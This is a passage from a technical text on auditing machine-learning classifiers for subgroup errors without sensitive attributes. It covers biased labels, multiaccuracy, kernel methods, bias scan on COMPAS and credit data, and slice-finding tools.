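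Even the 0/1 error can mislead when one kind of mistake matters more than the other. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and divided the 22,281 test images into 15 groups of similar images. In one group, the model was right 89% of the time, compared with 87% overall, but it detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. Few patients in this group had the condition, so missing most of them barely lowered the accuracy, and a search for low accuracy would have missed the group. In another group, the model detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the patients without one.

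The auditor can search for missed cases by keeping only the rows with label 1, and for false alarms by keeping only those with label 0. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) argues that the choice should depend on the decision the classifier informs. When a hospital predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, a missed patient goes home without extra support, while a false alarm takes up staff time, so the paper gives priority to missed cases. Restricting the rows also shrinks the sample, so a subgroup of 500 patients with 20 true cases offers only 20 chances to observe a miss.

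These rates also depend on how common the condition is in each group. Where few people are ill, correct scores tend to be low, so a smaller share of those who are ill reach the threshold. A high rate of missed cases can therefore harm a group even when its signed residual is zero, and correcting average scores will not remove that harm.

### When the recorded label is biased

All five measures treat the recorded label as the truth. Let y be the recorded label and y* the outcome that the auditor really cares about. Then

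f − y* = (f − y) + (y − y*).

The audit data reveal only the first term on the right. Suppose 30% of a subgroup are ill but doctors have diagnosed only 20%. A model that predicts 20% has an average residual of zero and passes the audit, although it underestimates illness by ten percentage points. A model that correctly predicts 30% appears to overestimate illness by ten percentage points, and lowering its predictions to match the diagnoses would make it underestimate illness too.

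Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically for the extra care. The algorithm did not use race, and its training label was the patient's medical costs in the following year.

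It did well when judged by that label. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A search for large differences in the residuals would have found little.

The algorithm did badly when judged by illness. At the 97th percentile of its risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Both results can hold because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

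Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% by risk |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. An auditor who kept cost as the label would not have found the problem, even with better features or a larger audit sample.

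How fully a model learns such a bias depends partly on whether its features identify the affected group. In an experiment in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers marked 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained disease classifiers on the altered data and tested them against the correct labels. Accuracy fell mainly for the mislabelled group when a model could easily use the images to tell the groups apart, and did not fall significantly otherwise. An audit without sensitive attributes also works best when the features identify the group, so a biased label can escape detection in the data that seem most suitable for the audit.

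Biased labels in the audit sample can themselves cause harm. Stanley and colleagues trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue. In the training data, they labelled dense cases as not dense for 30% of the patients with moderately dense tissue whose images came from the largest equipment manufacturer. They then set the decision threshold to give 10% false positives on a validation sample. With correct validation labels, the model detected 89.8% of dense cases on that manufacturer's images. With the same bias in the validation labels, it detected only 51.8%. The model was the same both times, so correct validation labels would have prevented nearly all of the loss in detection.

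In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) looked directly for biased labels, in this case outlines that people had drawn around objects in images. They trained models on part of the data and flagged places in the remaining images where a model confidently disagreed with the outline. They then compared how often this happened in different groups, and in which direction. They note that the flags can also reflect the model's own systematic errors. A model that has learned the annotators' bias will agree with the biased outlines, so the method will flag too little.

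*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a different check to the health-cost problem, based on how learnable each group's data are. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed by 0.47 between Black and white patients when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when the label was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed by race for every label, so a difference alone does not show that a label is bad. Both checks also require group membership data, which the auditor lacks.

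A second outcome is more useful. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing predictions with an independent measure of need. An auditor who has such a measure can put it on the same scale as the original outcome and search the difference between the two as they would a residual. Without any record of race, this might reveal patients in certain districts whose costs are low for their level of illness.

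The second outcome may itself be biased. The number of diagnosed conditions, for instance, depends on who sees a doctor. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* gives the example of untested patients recorded as negative, whose label means only that nobody tested them. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, and found that Black patients at the same risk score were less healthy on those measures too.

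### Choosing the features

For tabular data, the auditor should start with every input the model uses and add any other available columns. A column that exists only for the audit sample, such as answers to a follow-up survey, can help find a subgroup. It cannot be part of the correction, because the correction has to work on new applicants, whose survey answers are not available.

An image has no columns of features, so the auditor needs a representation, a list of numbers that describes it. Kim and colleagues compared three for their gender classifier. One came from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. The other two came from the classifier's last layer and the layer before it. The search and correction procedure was otherwise the same. The table gives the percentage error rates on the balanced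 portraits after correction.

| Representation | Everyone | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 3.9 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Classifier's last layer | 4.3 | 13.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Layer before the last | 5.1 | 17.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder keeps information, such as skin colour, that the classifier has partly discarded. The autoencoder needs skin colour to reconstruct a face well, so training pushes it to keep that information. Training a gender classifier only rewards separating women from men, so the network can discard skin colour if it does not help with that on the training images.

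For example, suppose the classifier's last layer gives 100 faces the same representation and a 0.1 probability of being female. Ten are dark-skinned women, ten are dark-skinned men and eighty are light-skinned men. The search cannot separate these faces, and their average residual is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so it finds nothing. A representation that also keeps skin colour lets the search separate the 20 dark-skinned faces. Half of them are women, so their average residual is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

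The experiment is weak evidence for this explanation. The error rates for dark-skinned women fit 11, 12 and 15 mistakes among 88 women, so the three representations differ by at most four mistakes. Even if all four differences favoured the same representation, a result that one-sided would arise by chance one time in eight. On a second, less balanced set of faces, the error rates for Black women were 8.2%, 8.8% and 8.8%, which fit 12, 13 and 13 mistakes among 147 women. On the portraits, the autoencoder version also made the most mistakes on men, so some of its advantage on women may come from a stronger overall shift towards predicting "female".

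A classifier also does not always discard the information that identifies a group. When a group's labels are biased, recognising the group helps the classifier predict those labels. Stanley and colleagues found that mislabelling images from one of the smaller manufacturers mainly changed how the network represented that manufacturer's images, although they had not trained it to recognise manufacturers.

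An auditor who has attribute labels for a few hundred images can test a representation by training a simple model to predict the attribute from it and measuring its accuracy on other images. Without such labels, an autoencoder or another general-purpose network is the safer choice. It is often the only choice, because an auditor with black-box access cannot read the classifier's internal layers.

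## Searching by training a second model to predict the errors

Once the auditor has fixed the sample, the error measure and the features, they can look for groups with large average residuals. Checking every combination of features quickly becomes impractical, so a common alternative is to train a second, simpler model, the auditing model, to predict the residual from the features. If it predicts the residuals of new people better than chance, the classifier's errors follow a pattern, and the people with the largest predicted residuals are a group worth investigating.

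### Multiaccuracy

A test function c(x) assigns each person a number between −1 and 1 on the basis of their features. To test a single subgroup, the auditor sets c(x) to 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The average of c(x) times the residual is then the subgroup's average residual multiplied by its share of the population. A classifier is multiaccurate for a class C of test functions, with tolerance α, if

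E[c(x)(f(x) − y)] ≤ α for every c in C.

The class normally contains −c whenever it contains c, so the condition limits under-prediction as well as over-prediction.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multiaccuracy together with the stronger condition of multicalibration. Kim and colleagues then built an audit for multiaccuracy in which a learning algorithm receives the features and residuals, f(x) − y, of a sample and returns a function h(x) with values between −1 and 1. The auditor should estimate E[h(x)(f(x) − y)] on examples that the algorithm has not seen. The classifier passes if this expectation is at most the tolerance α.

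C cannot contain every possible function, because then only a nearly perfect classifier could pass. Kim and colleagues suggest classes that a simple algorithm can learn from a modest sample, such as all groups defined by four conditions. One such group is renters under 30 in the South area who have lived at their address for less than two years.

For a group that the data do not record, the ideal test function is p(x), the share of members among people with features x. The visible part of the group's error, as defined earlier, is E[p(x)(f(x) − y)]. If C contains p, multiaccuracy limits the visible part to α. Otherwise, the limit is α + E|p(x) − c(x)|, where c is the function in C closest to p, because no residual exceeds 1 in absolute value. The auditor can therefore protect a group without knowing p, as long as C contains a function close to it.

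*Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient* (Bruns-Smith, Xie and Feller, 2025) describes multiaccuracy as a limit on a model's worst bias across many possible populations. Suppose researchers collect health data in New York and want to estimate average health in Raleigh, and assume that people with the same features have the same average outcome in both cities. If c(x) is how many times as common people with features x are in Raleigh as in New York, then E[c(x)(f(x) − y)] is the model's average error in Raleigh. An unrecorded group can be treated as another such population. For a model that uses only x, the assumption is then the same as the earlier condition for the hidden part to be zero.

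### One round of the search

Write r for the residual. An auditing model fitted by least squares minimises

E[(r − h(x))²] = E[r²] − 2E[h(x)r] + E[h(x)²].

Among functions h with the same average square, the one that predicts the residual r with the smallest mean squared error also has the largest E[h(x)r], so a good predictor of the residual is also a good test function.

Kim and colleagues used two kinds of auditing model. Ridge regression predicts the residual as a weighted sum of the features, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. A regression tree splits the sample by a yes/no question about one feature, choosing the question that most reduces the squared error, and then splits each part again. For each final part, or cell, it predicts the average residual. On the income data, they allowed five levels of questions, which give at most 32 cells. If the tree uses all 32,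 each cell holds on average about 94 of the 3,017 people searched.

Suppose the lender's auditor has two yes/no features, which divide the applicants into four equal cells.

| Applicants | Mean residual | Tree's prediction | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other areas, two years or more at address | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0275 |
| South area, two years or more | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0575 |
| Other areas, less than two years | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0275 |
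| South area, less than two years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1125 |

Splitting by area gives average residuals of 0.085 in the South and zero elsewhere. Splitting by time at address gives 0.07 and 0.015. The tree splits by area first, because that reduces the squared error more, then splits the South applicants by time at address. This isolates the cell with a residual of 0.15, although neither split alone gives a group average above 0.085.

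The auditor has to put the result on the right scale before comparing it with α. The tree's raw predictions are small, so E[h(x)r] is 0.0058, which would pass a tolerance of α = 0.01. A test function that is 1 in the worst cell and 0 elsewhere gives 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, which fails.

The linear model, shown here without a penalty, can only add an effect of area to an effect of time at address, so it understates the problem in the worst cell and predicts 0.0575 for settled South applicants, whose true average is 0.02. It would find nothing in the earlier example of race and gender, where residuals of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel for each attribute.

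Trees can miss that pattern too. Splitting first on race or gender doesn't reduce the squared error, so with hundreds of other features the tree will probably start with an irrelevant one. Adding products of features as extra columns helps both models, but the number of columns grows quickly.

The features should also include the classifier's own score, because a test on subgroup membership alone can miss errors that vary with the score. If high scores are too high and low scores too low in both of two subgroups, the errors can cancel within each subgroup, and only a test that uses the score will find them. A test on the score alone can also miss errors. If the residual at every score level is +0.1 in one subgroup and −0.1 in another of equal size, the residuals average to zero at each level, and finding the error requires subgroup membership. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) reports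 both kinds of failure in controlled audits. Those audits supplied subgroup membership directly, so the results don't show how well an auditor could infer it.

### Two rounds on photographs of faces

The auditing model can also help people see what the cases the classifier handles badly have in common. Kim and colleagues audited a gender classifier on the parliamentary portraits and ranked the test images by |h(x)|, the size of the auditing model's output. Before any correction, the classifier misclassified 39.8% of dark-skinned women, 5.2% of light-skinned women and at most 1% of men of either skin type.

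In the first round, the three highest-ranked portraits all showed women, both Black and white. The lowest-ranked portraits showed men in suits, and the researchers suggest that the classifier may have relied on suits to identify men. They then adjusted the classifier's scores using the first auditing model and trained another on the errors that remained. This time, the highest-ranked portraits all showed dark-skinned women. Neither auditing model used gender or skin colour as a feature.

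Light-skinned women ranked high in the first round even though the classifier rarely got them wrong. The auditing model was a ridge regression, so this may be the same effect as in the loan example, where a linear model attributed part of one cell's error to its neighbours. A developer who stopped after one round might have collected more photographs of women in general, when the shortage was mainly of dark-skinned women.

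The evidence consists of only a few images. Women made up 45% of the portraits, so the top three in a random ranking would all be women about 9% of the time. The second round is more convincing, because only 21% of the portraits showed dark-skinned women. The method also depends on someone looking at the images and noticing what they share. A loan auditor can't do this, because incomes and postcodes don't show what applicants look like.

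### Why small groups can keep large errors

If a group makes up a share γ of the population and has an average residual of b, its test function gives γb. The classifier therefore passes as long as b is at most α/γ.

| Group's share | Largest residual allowed at α = 0.01 | At α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With α = 0.01, the lender's model can still pass if it overestimates repayment chances by 20 percentage points for a group that makes up 5% of the population. For a group that makes up 1%, the condition allows any error.

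Other definitions of subgroup fairness have the same feature. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) multiply the gap in false-positive rates by the share of the population that belongs to the group and has a negative label. In their example, a gap of 20 percentage points in a group of 10% gives a value of 0.02. The weighting reflects how imprecise estimates are for small groups.

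A smaller α gives small groups more protection but needs much more data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guarantees that about 212,000 examples are enough to estimate 1,024 test functions simultaneously to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. For a million test functions, the figure rises only to about 351,000. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 multiplies either figure by 100. These are worst-case guarantees, and real audits usually have smaller sampling errors. For one 5% group chosen in advance, 2,500 loans with a typical spread of residuals give a standard error of about 0.002 on γb, but that still means an uncertainty of about 0.04 in the group's own average residual.

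### From average residuals to error rates

Multiaccuracy limits average residuals, but false positives and false negatives can cancel in an average, so a group with a small average residual can still have a high error rate. Kim and colleagues proved that multiaccuracy also limits a group's error rate if C contains a function that predicts the group's labels well.

Take a group S with share γ. Let t(x) be +1 for members with label 0, −1 for members with label 1, and 0 for everyone outside the group. Suppose C contains a function c whose average distance from t, E|c(x) − t(x)|, is at most τ. If the classifier is multiaccurate with tolerance α, its error rate in the group is at most

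2(α + τ)/γ.

In the proof, t(x) times a group member's residual is f(x) if the label is 0 and 1 − f(x) if the label is 1. Both equal the absolute residual, so positive and negative residuals don't cancel in the average. Using c instead of t changes the average by at most τ, so the absolute residuals in the group contribute at most α + τ to the population average. Each misclassified person has an absolute residual of at least 1/2, so the misclassified members of the group make up at most 2(α + τ) of the population. Dividing by γ bounds their share of the group.

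To see how large τ is in practice, suppose c is 0 outside the group and predicts the label with a simple yes/no rule inside it. Each time the rule is wrong, c and t differ by 2, so τ is twice the rule's error rate times γ. With α = 0.01, the limits are as follows.

| Group's share | Simple rule's error rate in the group | τ | Limit on the classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.05 | 24% |
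| 20% | 5% | 0.02 | 30% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.005 | 60% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.08 | 90% |

The classifier can't do very badly on a large group whose labels a simple rule predicts almost perfectly. But the upper limit on its error rate in that group is at least four times the simple rule's error rate, so the limit is uninformative once the rule is wrong 25% of the time. The guarantee will usually be useless for predicting loan repayment, where even the best rule makes many mistakes. It suits tasks like recognising what a photograph shows.

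Kim and colleagues also assume that the features determine the label, so their theorems do not cover groups whose outcomes differ from those of other people with identical records.

### Why rich classes are hard to search

A large enough sample can be used to test a million groups, but finding the worst one may take too long. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning. In agnostic learning, an algorithm uses labelled examples to look for the rule in some class that best predicts the labels, even if that rule is often wrong. In the weak version, the algorithm only has to find a rule that is somewhat better than guessing, whenever the class contains a good enough one.

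An algorithm that finds unfairly treated groups can also find predictive rules, and vice versa. For example, a lender approves half of all applicants, but approves 70% of a group that makes up a tenth of them. One rule for predicting the lender's decisions is that members of the group get approved and everyone else gets rejected. The rule is right about the approved members, who are 7% of applicants, and the rejected non-members, who are 47%. Its accuracy of 54% beats guessing by four points, which is twice the group's share of applicants times the 20-point gap between its approval rate and the overall rate.

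The same reasoning applies to residuals. The best test function with values +1 and −1 is the rule that best predicts the residual's sign, weighting each person by the absolute value of their residual.

Computer scientists have long had strong evidence that agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues extend those results to audits of approval rates and false-positive rates. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can search efficiently on every dataset, even for groups defined by a list of yes/no conditions or by a threshold on a weighted sum of features.

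Small classes of groups are still easy to search. With 20 yes/no features, there are 77,520 groups defined by exactly four conditions, and a computer can check them all. For richer classes, auditors use methods such as regression and decision trees, which often work but come with no guarantees. If such a method finds a disparity, that disparity exists in the sample, but the method may have missed a larger one.

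Kearns and colleagues tested how much their own search missed. They repeatedly retrained a classifier to reduce the disparities that a linear regression had found. The classifier predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. To check the regression, they used only two attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and computed the disparity directly for 400 groups. Before retraining, about 61% of the groups had a size-weighted disparity above 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds, none was above 0.0028, so the regression had not overlooked a large disparity among these groups.

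That result is encouraging, but a test with only two attributes is easy. Elsewhere in the study, models trained to be fair only on single attributes sometimes did slightly better than the subgroup method on both accuracy and measured subgroup fairness. This could not have happened if the searches had been exact, and the researchers attribute it to their imperfect learning methods.

Auditing that is hard in the worst case may still be easier on realistic data. In *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) studied approval rates when the features follow a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. They considered halfspaces, which are groups of people for whom a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is zero, each group contains exactly half the population, and their algorithm finds a group whose disparity is within any chosen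 margin of the largest. For a fixed margin, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, but it grows very steeply as the margin shrinks.

For halfspaces of any size, auditing stays hard even with Gaussian features. Hsu and colleagues construct a classifier that approves and rejects people in narrow alternating bands along a secret direction, with a little noise. Under a widely held cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these decisions from coin flips without knowing the direction, though anyone who knows it can immediately find an unfairly treated group. Even detecting that an unfair group exists is therefore intractable.

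The positive result is of limited use to auditors because they are usually looking for minorities rather than halves of the population, and their data are rarely Gaussian. Hsu and colleagues point to recent methods for checking whether a dataset has the properties their algorithm needs.

### Kernel multiaccuracy

The search is easy if the test functions are smooth weights instead of sharply defined groups. *Kernel Multiaccuracy* (Long, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses a class for which a formula gives the worst test function directly.

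A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two records are. The researchers use exp(−s‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they become more different, at a rate set by s. Their test functions are weighted sums of such similarity curves, and limits of such sums. Each function has a norm, a measure of its size and roughness, which must not exceed 1. Mathematicians call the full space of these functions, without the limit on the norm, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Its useful property is that the value c(x) equals the inner product of c with the similarity curve centred on x:

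c(x) = ⟨c, k(·, x)⟩.

Multiplying by the residual and averaging gives

E[c(x)r] = ⟨c, E[r k(·, x)]⟩.

The right-hand side is the inner product of c with a fixed function. As with arrows of length one, it is largest when c points in the same direction as that function. The worst test function, which Long and colleagues call the witness function, is therefore

c*(x) = (1/N) × the average of rᵢ k(x, xᵢ) over the audited people i,

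where N scales the norm to 1. No training is needed beyond choosing s.

The four applicants in the first table have residuals of −0.1, −0.6, +0.8 and −0.1. Suppose a new applicant has similarities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 to them. The average of residual times similarity is (−0.01 − 0.06 + 0.72 − 0.02)/4, or about 0.16 before scaling. The witness function is positive here because the new applicant closely resembles someone whose score was much too high, which suggests that the new applicant's score is too high as well.

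The correction subtracts a multiple of the witness function from the original score,

g(x) = f(x) − λc*(x),

and moves any result below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit. Long and colleagues divide their data into four parts: one to train the classifier, one to compute the witness function and choose s, one to choose λ and one for the final test. They take the smallest λ that brings the violation below the tolerance, which keeps the new scores as close as possible to the old ones.

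### What one subtraction leaves behind

One subtraction does not generally remove every violation in the class. Long and colleagues state that it does for the linear kernel, where similarity is the sum of the products of matching features, but their derivation requires the features to be uncorrelated and on the same scale. Ordinary least-squares regression adjusts for correlated features, and subtracting its predictions removes all linear correlation from the sample it was fitted on, as long as no score has to be clipped to stay between 0 and 1.

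With the similarity kernel, a single step corrects large groups more than small ones. Suppose the model over-predicts by 0.20 in two clusters of near-identical people, one with 90% of the population and the other with 5%. The witness function averages over everyone, so its value in each cluster is proportional to the cluster's share of the population, and is 18 times larger in the big cluster. A λ that removes all the error in the big cluster reduces the error in the small one only from 0.20 to about 0.19.

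Bruns-Smith and colleagues instead fit a kernel ridge regression to the residuals and add a single correction based on its predictions. In a cluster of n near-identical people, the regression predicts n/(n + κ) of the average residual, where κ is the ridge penalty. In a sample of 2,500 people, the small cluster has 125 members, so with κ = 10 the correction removes 125/135 of its error, leaving about 0.015. They proved that their estimator has low bias for every population whose make-up the kernel can describe, and the smallest possible variance in large samples. They developed it for estimating averages and similar summaries, and leave open whether the result extends to the classification setting of Long and colleagues.

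### The census experiments

Long and colleagues first tried their method on artificial data. A logistic regression was right 85% of the time on two interlocking crescents of points, and the witness function's values had a correlation of 0.83 with the regression's errors on new points.

They then used US census data for four yes/no prediction tasks: income, public health coverage, employment and whether someone had moved house. Each task used data from two states. They trained four kinds of classifier, repeated each experiment five times and compared their correction with two existing methods that correct a model over many rounds. One of these, MCBoost, builds on Kim and colleagues' method.

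The main measure was the kernel multiaccuracy error, the average of the witness function times the residual on new data. In most experiments, one subtraction brought it below the target of 0.01, and the classifiers still ranked positive cases above negative ones about as well as before, or better. MCBoost achieved similar reductions but needed repeated updates. The neural networks already had almost no kernel error, as expected of models that fit their features well.

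The comparison favours the new method, because that method minimises the same quantity the researchers used to score all the methods. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods might do better with other test functions. In the appendix, they report that isotonic calibration, a standard rescaling of scores that preserves their order, had a significantly lower kernel error than the new method in 20 of 40 benchmarks, yet they present this as support for the new method. One of these two statements is presumably a mistake.

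Even with a kernel error of 0.01, a group that makes up 5% of the data can also still have an average residual of 0.20, because the test functions never exceed 1. The limit on the average residual is looser for groups with sharp or complicated boundaries, because a function that follows such a boundary has a norm above 1, and the limit rises in proportion to the function's norm.

The experiments do not show whether any demographic group benefited, because the researchers reported overall measures but no error rates by race or sex. They leave open how the witness function relates to such groups.

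## Searching tables for groups that a short rule can describe

A ridge regression or a kernel gives each person a number, and it can be hard to explain who gets a high number. An auditor may prefer a rule such as "under 25 and male". Anyone with the data can find the people who satisfy the rule, compare their scores with their outcomes and argue about whether the difference matters. For *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) interviewed three specialists in subgroup analysis, who particularly valued clear-cut rules for explaining a model's behaviour to less technical colleagues.

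### How many rules there are

Suppose a table has four features with five values each, such as age band, income band, area and type of job. If each condition names a single value, as in "under 25 and in the South", each feature has six options (one of its five values, or no condition). That gives 6^4 − 1 = 1,295 rules, excluding the one with no conditions.

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2017) also lets a condition list several values, such as "in the South or East area". A feature with five values then has 2^5 − 1 = 31 possible conditions, including the one that allows all five. Four such features define 31^4 = 923,521 subgroups, and a fifth raises the total to about 29 million.

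A wide table allows too many rules to read through, even if each condition matches only a single value. With 100 yes/no features, Sivaraman and colleagues count more than 1.3 million rules of up to three conditions.

### How bias scan scores a subgroup

Zhang and Neill's bias scan method searches for the subgroup whose outcomes differ most clearly from the model's scores. It works with odds (a probability divided by one minus that probability), so a score of 0.60 means odds of 1.5.

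The null hypothesis is that the model's odds, f/(1 − f), are right for everyone. The alternative is that the true odds are q times the model's odds in a subgroup S and equal to them for everyone else. The model under-predicts for S if q is above 1 and over-predicts if q is below 1.

Under the alternative, a member of S has label 1 with probability qf/(1 − f + qf). This is q/(1 − f + qf) times the probability under the null hypothesis. For label 0, the same ratio is 1/(1 − f + qf). Taking logarithms and adding them up over the members gives

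score(S) = max over q of [ ln q · Σ yᵢ − Σ ln(1 − fᵢ + q fᵢ) ].

Zhang and Neill applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among 1,215 defendants with more than five prior offences, the average predicted rate of reoffending was 0.60 and the observed rate was 0.72. If everyone in the group has a prediction of 0.60, the predicted odds are 1.5 and the observed odds are 0.72/0.28 = 2.57, so the best q is 1.71. The score is

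1,215 × [0.72 × ln 1.71 − ln(0.40 + 1.71 × 0.60)] ≈ 1,215 × 0.0314 ≈ 38.

The recorded outcomes are therefore about e^38 times as likely under the alternative as under the null hypothesis.

The bias scan score grows roughly with the size of the group times the square of its average residual. Multiaccuracy uses size times the average residual, so bias scan gives more weight to large errors in small groups. In a sample of 2,500 people whom the classifier scores at 0.60, a residual of 0.02 in half the sample and a residual of 0.20 in 5% of it count equally for multiaccuracy, but their bias scan scores are about 1 and 10.

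### Searching one feature at a time

Bias scan fixes the conditions on all features but one and finds the best set of values for that one, so it doesn't have to score every subgroup. Suppose the scan is searching for under-prediction by the lender's model, which gives a score of 0.50 to 500 applicants in each of four areas. The shares who repay are 62% in the South, 58% in the East, 51% in the West and 48% in the North.

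| Areas included | Share who repaid | Score |
|---|---|---|
| South | 62% | 14.5 |
| South, East | 60% | 20.1 |
| South, East, West | 57% | 14.7 |
| All four | 54.75% | 9.0 |

South and East together score higher than either alone (East scores 6.4), so the scan can combine weak signals into a stronger one.

The four areas form 15 possible sets, but the scan has to score at most four of them. For a fixed q, each area adds its own amount to the total, so the best set contains exactly the areas whose amounts are positive. As q rises above 1, areas drop out of the best set one at a time and never return. A feature with m values therefore produces at most m candidate sets instead of 2^m − 1.

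The scan then removes the condition on another feature, chooses the best values for that feature, and continues cycling through the features in random order until the score stops rising. It can get stuck at a subgroup that no change to a single feature would improve, even though a better subgroup exists. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) explains that the remedy is to restart from many random subgroups and keep the best result. This makes it likely, but not certain, that the scan finds the highest-scoring subgroup. Zhang and Neill use simulation to test whether that subgroup's score could have arisen by chance.

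### Results on COMPAS and credit data

The COMPAS data, published by the news organisation ProPublica, cover 6,172 defendants. They include age, race, sex, prior offences, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years. After the first scan, Zhang and Neill added the number of prior offences to the model, scanned again and found the last two groups below. The q and score columns are calculated as if everyone in a group had the same prediction.

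| Group | People | Predicted | Observed | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than five prior offences | 1,215 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.71 | 38 |
| No prior offences | 2,085 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 37 |
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 22 |
| Women charged with misdemeanours, in five of the ten risk groups | 202 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 14 |

COMPAS assigns people to risk groups from 1 to 10 and gives no probability, so Zhang and Neill first fitted a logistic regression that turned each risk group into a predicted reoffending rate. This made the average residual in every risk group about zero before the scan. The first two findings therefore mean that prior offences predict reoffending beyond what the risk group captures, not that COMPAS misstated a probability.

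The rule for women covers risk groups 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10, for no obvious reason. A scan that is allowed to pick any set of values can easily fit noise. Zhang and Neill discourage such selections by penalizing conditions that list several values. For young men, the penalty cut the rule from four features to two, removing race and risk group, while the score fell only from 28.6 to 24.5. An auditor without race data could therefore have found the same group. For women, the penalty cut the rule from five features to three and the score from 17.0 to 16.0.

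On a credit dataset, the scan found 825 borrowers who had used more than 15% of their credit limit and had been late by 30–59, 60–89 and at least 90 days on separate occasions. A lasso, which is a linear regression with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, predicted that 90% of them would become seriously delinquent, but 79% did. These borrowers made up 1.7% of the dataset but 470 of the 496 borrowers that the model ranked riskiest (the top 1%). Multiplying their predicted odds by a constant to correct the overestimate left 286 of them in the top 1%.

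Zhang and Neill also held out half of the data in several such tests. The significant subgroups had smaller errors in the held-out half, but in the same direction.

### A test on planted errors

Zhang and Neill compared bias scan with a lasso that searches the residuals. They generated data with four features of six values each, shifted the log-odds of 100 people by 1.5, and set both methods to raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

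When all 100 people shared one combination of two or three values, the lasso did better than bias scan. When the same people spanned 4 to 16 related combinations, the lasso detected the error about 25% of the time and bias scan about 60%. With eight combinations of three values, bias scan identified 75% of the affected people, and 80% of those it flagged were affected. The lasso identified 35% of the affected people, and 45% of those it flagged were affected.

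The lasso has to find each combination separately, and each contains few people. Bias scan can cover them all with one rule, but only because the researchers planted the errors in the kind of group it searches for. It would lose this advantage if the errors were spread over unrelated combinations.

### Searching from short rules to long ones

Other methods allow one value per condition and score the rules in order of length, first single conditions such as "under 25" or "male", then pairs, then triples. The rules form a lattice, in which each rule sits below the shorter rules it contains.

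Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a tool of this kind called Slice Finder. It compares the average loss L in a slice with the average loss in the rest of the sample, and divides by the typical spread σ of individual losses:

effect size = √2 × (L_slice − L_rest) / √(σ²_slice + σ²_rest).

The auditor sets a minimum effect size, such as 0.4. Slice Finder reports the slices that exceed this minimum and pass a significance test, giving priority to short rules and then to large groups. It does not search for narrower slices inside a slice it has already reported.

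On census data, the top slice for a model that predicts income was married people, who made up 14,065 of about 30,000 records and had an effect size of 0.58. Seven years later, Sivaraman and colleagues' tool ranked almost the same group first in the same data. Their model misclassified 25.3% of married people with no capital gains or losses, compared with 11.6% of people overall. Neither result shows that the scores for married people are too high or too low, because their incomes may be harder to predict, for example if they are split more evenly around the $50,000 threshold.

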